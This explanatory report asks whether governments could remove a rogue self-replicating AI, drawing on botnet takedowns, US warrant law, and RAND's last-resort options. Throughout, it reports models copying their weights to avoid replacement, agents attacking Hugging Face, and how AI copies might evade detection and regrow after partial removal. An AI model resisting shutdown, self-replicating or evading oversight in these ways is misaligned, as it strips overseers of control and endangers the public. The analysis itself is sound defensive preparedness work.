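It's less clear that an AI would resist a shutdown, though Air and colleagues cite two experiments in which some models did something similar. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of a group of servers and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models tried to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. Researchers set up both situations, so the results don't show how often an AI would do this on its own. Police planning an operation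 would still have to assume that the AI might react.

With light programs, defenders can largely solve this problem by cutting off the model first. Nothing is then left that can plan a response, so they can clean the victims' computers at their own pace, as the FBI could with PlugX.

Full copies of an AI are harder to remove because each can respond on its own once it detects the operation. The FBI and its partners planned to clean all of Snake's victims at once for a similar reason, but the FBI had only eight computers to clean. Since Palisade's agents could make a copy in an hour or less, defenders facing hundreds of copies in many countries would have to remove nearly all of them within about that time, or block their connections before removing them. Police reached Qakbot's online computers about that fast, but only because each one checked for orders every few minutes and accepted the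 order it received.

### Arrests, money and cloud companies

Only the 911 S5 takedown ended with the botnet's alleged leader in custody. An AI that acted on its own would have no such person behind it, but many rogue AIs might. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which 70% of rogue AIs exist to earn money, and most of these pay some of it to the people or companies that released them. Police could follow those payments, as the FBI did with Qakbot's ransoms.

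An AI that runs entirely on hijacked computers doesn't need money. Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing power. But few hijacked computers are suitable, so an AI trying to grow would have a strong reason to rent processors. A cloud company can see who is paying, how, and for what kind of machine.

In Ånestrand's scenario, one provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency and running programs that need an unusual amount of memory, and guesses that an AI controls them. Reporting this would probably mean losing the servers without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the model and sells access to it on the dark web.

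The botnet cases also give reason to doubt that providers would raise the alarm. 911 S5 leased dozens of servers from American companies, but investigators came across it through a card fraud, and no hosting company seems to have tipped them off. Customer records were very useful once police knew which servers to look for. To find a rogue AI by themselves, cloud companies will need to check customers more thoroughly than 911 S5's hosting companies apparently did.

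Barnett proposes making that easier. He wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent over the internet instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. He also suggests that new chips should have to prove their location to work.

### Could anyone shut down an AI that had spread?

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a co-author of its replication paper, has warned that the world is close to the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. The steep rise in success rates from one Claude model to the next supports part of this warning. Air and colleagues also argue that a self-spreading agent can't be contained at a single point, because defenders would have to disable every copy. Conficker, which was still on nearly a million computers after six years, shows how hard that is.

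But Conficker could infect any Windows PC that lacked the patch, while a full copy of an AI needs a machine with a powerful processor and a weakness it can exploit. Palisade's researchers gave every target both. Whether Ladish is right about the near future depends largely on how many such machines are on the real internet, which his team's experiments did not measure.

In November 2024, METR described a broader version of the danger, which it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Such agents could buy or rent processors with money they had earned or stolen, and the botnet cases test only the part of this argument about renting. Emotet's operators rented their upper-tier servers for years, and police needed almost two and a half years to prepare the takeover.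 When police acted, one set of servers led them to the others because all of them belonged to one system. Copies of an AI that had no contact with each other would give investigators much less to follow.

There are also reasons to expect such copies to stay few. An AI that runs scams and pays for processors becomes easier to find the more it does, because victims complain and payments leave records. Governments could probably keep it to a small share of the world's processors. This is compatible with METR's concern, since an AI too small to compete with a large company can still be very hard to eliminate.

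METR's later study of the Hugging Face attack shows that agents can organise themselves. But their model ran on OpenAI's computers, so the attack isn't evidence of whether a model that had copied itself elsewhere would survive. AI companies have meanwhile given replication less weight when deciding what they can release. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

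Ånestrand quantifies the problem in the most detail. In his scenario, people release the first rogue AIs in mid-2026, after a developer publishes a capable open-weight model. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by spring 2027. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they target the most harmful ones first and start monitoring computing power.

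Hijacked home and office computers could hardly support that many. If 1% of Emotet's 50,000 remaining machines could run a small model, 100,000 instances would need about 200 botnets of that size, so nearly all of them would have to run on rented or hijacked servers. None of the incidents in the previous section comes close to his figure for late 2026. His account of the response is more convincing because it matches what police already do in Operation Endgame, where they choose the services that do the most damage, raid them repeatedly and accept that others will survive.

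Barnett focuses on the most dangerous systems and thinks shutting one down "could prove extraordinarily difficult" after its release. He also argues that a government couldn't prove to others that it had deleted a model, because training one already creates many copies on different chips. OpenAI's clean-up gives this some support, because it missed a related model on the company's own computers for ten days.

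*Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smarter than humans would escape before anyone saw a problem, hiding its plans until it had, for example, smaller copies of itself running on stolen computers. Barnett and the book's authors all work at MIRI, so this is not independent support for Barnett. OpenAI's slow reaction in July shows that a company can fail to notice what its agents are doing, but not that agents can hide well, because Hugging Face was able to reconstruct what these agents had done.

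Snake stayed hidden on some computers for years, partly because its operators infected very few. A rogue AI would face the same tradeoff, since each extra machine would give it more computing power but also give defenders another chance to discover it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more sceptical reading of the Toronto worm, treating it as stronger evidence that an AI can adapt its attacks than that it can operate unseen. Defenders can still stop the worm spreading by dividing up networks, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and installing patches. According to the paper, though, a widely distributed worm might keep running after its original attacker has gone.

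These measures work only where somebody applies them, and most of Conficker's victims didn't. Hugging Face acted and the attack ended, although many of the agents' runs had already stopped. Machines that can run a large model usually belong to companies and data centres with staff who can do this work. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about full copies than about light programs, which could remain on a forgotten router for years.

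### What partial removal would achieve

Botnet operators have rebuilt their networks from very little. GameOver Zeus started again without any of its old bots, and Emotet came back through TrickBot. An AI could also start again from a single surviving copy, so removing most of the copies might delay it only briefly.

Suppose an AI runs on 1,000 machines and defenders clean 950 of them. If each of the remaining 50 copies makes one new copy a week, the number doubles every week and is back at 1,000 after a little more than four weeks. In general:

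doublings needed to recover = log₂(1 ÷ share that survives)

Returning to the original number takes 4.3 doublings if 5% survive, 6.6 if 1% survive and about 10 if 0.1% survive. Each tenfold cut in survivors adds only about 3.3 doublings.

The calculation assumes that the AI can keep growing, which isn't guaranteed. Its numbers rise only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successful new copy before someone removes it. In Palisade's experiments, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of their runs, excluding refusals, so each would need about 11 attempts to replace itself. Those runs targeted servers with planted weaknesses and suitable processors. If only one in a hundred servers on the real internet were like that, a copy would need about 1,100 attempts. Many of those attempts would fail quickly, so they might not take long, and better models would need fewer.

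Defenders can lower a by finding copies sooner, and p by patching, replacing stolen logins and dividing networks. Removal without repair leaves p unchanged, which is why the KV botnet's operators could go straight back to the same kinds of device.

Partial removal also reduces a rogue AI's capacity to think, because it thinks on the machines it has taken. A criminal gang doesn't have this weakness. Qakbot's alleged leader lost his botnet but, according to prosecutors, kept collecting ransoms by other methods, because he still had his skills, his contacts and some of his money. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for every target, so a similar worm that lost half its processors could attack only about half as many computers in the same time. Removing light programs would slow it much less, since they do little of the computing, so defenders with limited time should go after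 the machines that run the model first.

How much the last copy matters depends on the model. Barnett notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. A few surviving copies of such a system would be a nuisance comparable to the remaining Conficker infections. If the model is open-weight, anyone could download it again even after every hijacked copy was destroyed, but removal would still take away the stolen logins and the access to other computers that the running agents had built up. If the developer had kept a dangerous model's weights private, one surviving copy could be enough for the AI to start again, or for a criminal to find and pass on.

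## Who could order and carry out a removal across many countries

Cleaning hundreds of machines in many countries at nearly the same time requires both legal authority and technical access. No court or police force has that authority everywhere. The US government's authority over infected computers in the United States has grown since 2011, when a court first allowed it to send commands to them.

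### Coreflood, 2011

Coreflood stole financial information by recording what people typed. It infected more than 2 million computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. On April 12, 2011, the US government seized five of its command servers, and a federal court in Connecticut allowed substitutes to replace them. When an infected computer called in, a substitute server told Coreflood to stop running. The order required no permission from the computer's owner, according to eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data*, which quoted an FBI official calling the actions "the first of their kind in the United States".

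The government got this order through a civil lawsuit against 13 unnamed people. It sent them the court papers by email, and by courier where it had an address that wasn't plainly false. None came forward to object. Prosecutors used a civil lawsuit again in 2014 against the GameOver Zeus botnet.

The U.S. government did much less against Coreflood than was technically possible. The Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) shows that it sent the stop command only to computers in the United States and passed the addresses of foreign ones to police in their countries. Owners could opt out of the stop command. Coreflood also had an uninstall command, but the FBI planned to use it only for identified victims who had signed a consent form. One reason for caution, according to a Dell SecureWorks researcher in Dark Reading's *Coreflood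 Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*, was that a bot that deleted itself might crash the computer. The FBI eventually uninstalled Coreflood from 19,000 computers.

Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, so the substitute servers had to keep repeating the stop command, and the government asked the court for another thirty days. The government reported that daily calls from infected computers in the United States had fallen by nearly 90% within ten days. But calls from abroad, where no computer received the command, had fallen by more than 75%, so much of the decline probably had other causes. The government pointed out that Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies could catch up with it. The last day on the government's chart, April 22, was also Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off.

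The stop command still helped owners who knew they were infected. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could focus on repairs instead of rushing to stop data loss.

### One warrant for 94 districts

Rule 41 generally let a US judge issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The Justice Department argued that a large botnet investigation might need action in all 94 districts, and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was impossible in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). A separate problem arose in 2013, when a judge refused the FBI a warrant to hack a computer whose location was unknown. Five months later, the department proposed changing Rule 41 to deal with both problems, according to *A Warrant to Hack* (Lerner, 2016).

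The Supreme Court sent the change to Congress on April 28, 2016, to take effect on December 1 unless Congress stopped it. Senator Ron Wyden led the opposition. On the last day, he told the Senate that one judge with one warrant could authorise the hacking of thousands or possibly millions of devices, and that Congress had not held a single hearing on the change (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2016). His office also stressed that most of the computers searched would belong to victims. Other lawmakers joined him in asking how the Justice Department would keep investigators from seeking out a friendly judge, how it tested its methods, and whether it intended to "clean" infected devices.

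Assistant Attorney General Leslie Caldwell wrote in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* that the changes to Rule 41 followed three years of deliberation, with written comments and public testimony. The changes took effect, and a bill to repeal them died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Stopping Mass Hacking Act* (2017).

It was reasonable to question whether the rule allows cleaning, because it covers only searching, seizing and copying and doesn't mention deleting or altering software. Prosecutors deal with this by treating the malware as evidence or a tool of the crime, which a warrant lets them seize. Under the new rule, the FBI redirected the peer-to-peer botnet Kelihos to a sinkhole. In Cyclops Blink, a botnet run by Russian military intelligence, it removed malware from the hacked devices that relayed commands but did not access the thousands of bots they controlled.

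In April 2021 the Department of Justice (2021) asked a Texas court to let FBI agents search privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers and uninstall web shells, small programs through which hackers could return. The operation comes closer than most botnet cases to removing full copies of an AI, because the agents connected to each server instead of waiting for it to contact them.

### The Emotet warrants

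A warrant under Rule 41 normally lasts 14 days, but Emotet's bots fetched updates on their own schedules. The FBI therefore used three warrants in less than a month before agent Blair Newman applied for a fourth on February 22, 2021.

Because foreign police had placed the file, Newman asked for the warrant only "out of an abundance of caution", according to the Justice Department. The US Constitution's limits on searches generally don't bind foreign police, but they can apply when US agents are partners in the search. The request took the FBI little effort, and it would have made any later challenge from an American computer owner much harder.

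### Whether Rule 41 would cover an AI

A computer that an AI had broken into would probably count as damaged under the rule, since taking over a server would impair it at least as much as Emotet did. If an AI used only a few large servers in fewer than five districts, investigators could instead use ordinary warrants for each place.

The crime could be harder to establish with a rogue AI. The rule applies to investigations under a law on damaging computers, and the provision Newman relied on covers someone who "knowingly" sends a program or command and "intentionally" causes damage. This fits a person who releases an AI to attack others, but not a case where nobody intended the attack, as seems to have happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators might use another part of the law that requires less intent, but a judge would have to accept that some person or company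 had broken it. A civil suit like the one in the Coreflood case has a similar problem because it needs a defendant.

These difficulties concern hijacked machines, since a hosting company or the AI's developer can switch off its own.

### The dispute over police code on private computers

By the time of the Qakbot takedown, the FBI no longer waited for owners' written consent. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely…* accepted that the operation had probably done some good but objected to the precedent. It quoted an FBI source saying victims would not be told. People who don't know the FBI has been on their computer can't check what it did there, and would have trouble challenging any evidence it found. Before the rule changed, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2016) had also raised concerns about notice and the lack of guidelines to protect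 people's privacy.

The FBI's uninstaller went to computers that contacted Qakbot's relays using Qakbot's own protocol, and the warrant covered only infected machines in touch with the botnet. This contradicts one part of Techdirt's criticism, the suspicion that the FBI had sent its software to any computer it could reach and only afterwards worked out which were infected.

The rule requires "reasonable efforts" to give owners a copy of the warrant, though prosecutors often ask for a delay. In practice, the FBI posts a notice on its website and asks internet providers to tell their customers. Someone who never hears from their provider will probably never learn of the search. The critics are right about this. Sending a visible message to each computer during the operation would be an improvement, though it would also alert operators who still had access.

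The evidence so far on damage supports the government. The FBI tested its files, the warrants barred agents from collecting people's documents, and outside analysts who took apart the Emotet and Qakbot files found mistakes but no harm to the computers. But those files were small programs with one job. Stopping a full copy of an AI on a hijacked server would usually mean taking control of the server, with access to everything else on it. The FBI would find it harder to test its method in advance and to promise a judge that it would leave the rest of the server alone. It would also have to tell a hijacked copy of an open-weight model from one that the owner was running on purpose.

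### Germany, Japan and countries that took no part

The German debate about the Emotet uninstallation arose because German law separates investigating crimes from averting danger. Averting danger falls mainly to the police forces of the 16 states, and the federal criminal police, the BKA, have only narrow powers to do it, chiefly against terrorism. Redirecting the bots to a police server helped to identify victims and secure evidence, so it could count as investigation. Deleting the malware three months later produced no evidence and looked more like averting danger. In the BKA's favour, the program that shut down on April 25 was the police's own, so one could also see the deletion as the police withdrawing their software.

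Eight countries ran the Emotet operation, but the clean-up file went to bots throughout the world, and most countries with infected computers had no part in the decision to send it. As a general rule of international law, police may not act in another country without its consent. The police could answer that they had only changed a file on a server in their own country, and that the bots had downloaded it. The FBI's position in the Qakbot case was weaker, because it contacted the relays itself and its warrant covered only US computers. Governments had little reason to complain about a free clean-up. They might have more reason if foreign police took control of a hospital's or a ministry's servers to look for an AI.

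In May 2025 Japan passed a law on active cyber defence that explicitly covers attacks from abroad. It lets the police, and in serious cases the armed forces, get into servers used for an attack and disable them. An independent commission must normally approve this beforehand, and officers must consult the foreign minister if the server is in another country. The law authorises the action only under Japanese law, so the country where the server is located may still regard it as a violation of its sovereignty.

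### RAND's three last resorts

An AI that threatened people on a large scale might leave no time to ask every government for permission. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States might use alone and at short notice, and finds serious problems with all of them.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, but strong fields cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A building with metal walls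 and no windows cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. The pulses could wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer thinks that if the defenders knew which data centres the AI was using, they would do better to cut the power to them.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do. Vermeer considers three ways:

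- The large backbone companies could withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send traffic. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The operators of the 13 root servers of the domain name system could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American, so this is easier to arrange, but stored copies would keep most names working for about a day.
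- Crews could disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Hitting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but other routes would remain.

Vermeer doubts that losing domain names would hinder a capable AI, which could use IP addresses directly, as the Emotet and Qakbot bots did. An internet shutdown would also contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to coordinate the removal without the internet. Defenders would lose their best tools, because every remote removal in the botnet cases depended on infected computers being online.

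The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete it. He considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative. A hunter that people can reliably control may be too constrained to beat the rogue AI, but it could have whole data centres at its disposal while the rogue AI had to find machines to hijack.

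A program to remove a rogue AI from hijacked computers would raise stronger versions of every objection to the Qakbot uninstaller. It would have to break into computers, whereas the uninstaller used a connection that the malware had already opened. Some of the computers it entered might also turn out to be clean. In 2011 the US government hesitated even to send the Coreflood botnet a delete command that was already built into the malware.

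### An exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND also tested how officials might decide by running the same two-hour exercise four times in spring 2025, with participants playing the president's national security team. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the team learns that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading around the world.

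Participants got stuck on who was responsible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, but they found steps that made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

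Many participants thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to counter. They wanted a detailed plan before any crisis, backup systems, communications the AI could not have compromised, and a back channel to China. They were also unsure whether the government could switch off particular kinds of machines, many of which companies own and some of which come from abroad.

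The exercise raises good questions but is weak evidence of what a government would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the scenario gave them the answer after a week. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a week is not an unreasonable guess. Eleven days passed between the first recorded action and Hugging Face learning whose model had attacked it, and it learned this only because OpenAI had records of its own agents. If an AI were running on hijacked servers, there might be no company able to recognise the model as its own.

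### Emergency plans

Few people have published plans for removing an AI that is already loose. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, writes that very little work covers what to do once an AI operates outside human control. His framework divides the task into response (containing the AI and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the harm). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, includes advice to governments on protecting model weights and to developers on building a culture of safety. Those steps would make an escape less likely but wouldn't help clean a hijacked server in another country.

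Few people work on this. Vermeer also co-wrote the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. Their agreement that plans are lacking is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than several independent findings would be.

OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 is the closest a laboratory has come to a real emergency response. Because it dealt with the company's own computers, staff could delete accounts and switch off models without a warrant or a foreign government's consent, but the clean-up was still incomplete at first.

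### How much time there would be

The Department of Justice has said that botnet operations often take "months or more to plan". The cases bear this out:

| Operation | Time before the defenders acted |
|---|---|
| Snake | Nearly 20 years of investigation |
| 911 S5 | About three years and five months, from the first fraud inquiry to the arrest |
| Emotet | Almost two and a half years |
| PlugX | About ten months, from taking over the address to the French clean-up |
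| Qakbot | At least two months inside the administrators' computers |
| Conficker C | Less than three weeks to recruit registries in more than 100 countries |

These figures overstate the minimum time needed, because the investigators had no deadline and sometimes waited to learn more. But an AI might be spreading in the meantime. If its copies doubled every week, as in the previous section's example, and found enough suitable machines, they would multiply eightfold in the three weeks that Conficker's defenders had, and more than 250-fold in two months.

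There may be some warning. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, expects that any loss of control of an AI would be gradual at first. OpenAI could have used the weeks after its first security alert in June 2026 to prepare, if anyone had understood what the alert meant.

Getting court approval was seldom the slow part. The FBI applied for the Qakbot warrant four days before it acted, and it planned to act against Snake about four days after a judge signed the warrant for that operation. Investigators spent most of their time finding the servers, getting the keys and testing the commands. They can't do much of this in advance for an AI they have never seen, although they could practise on open-weight models.

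Cooperation between countries would be easier for governments to prepare. Defenders against the Conficker worm arranged it in under three weeks because they already had a working group and because they asked every registry to do the same simple thing, which was to block a list of domain names. No registry had to touch a victim's computer. For an AI, the equivalent would be to ask cloud companies and data centres to isolate certain machines and preserve the evidence. Governments could agree beforehand on who may send such a request, how to check that it is genuine, and what to do if the usual communications have failed.
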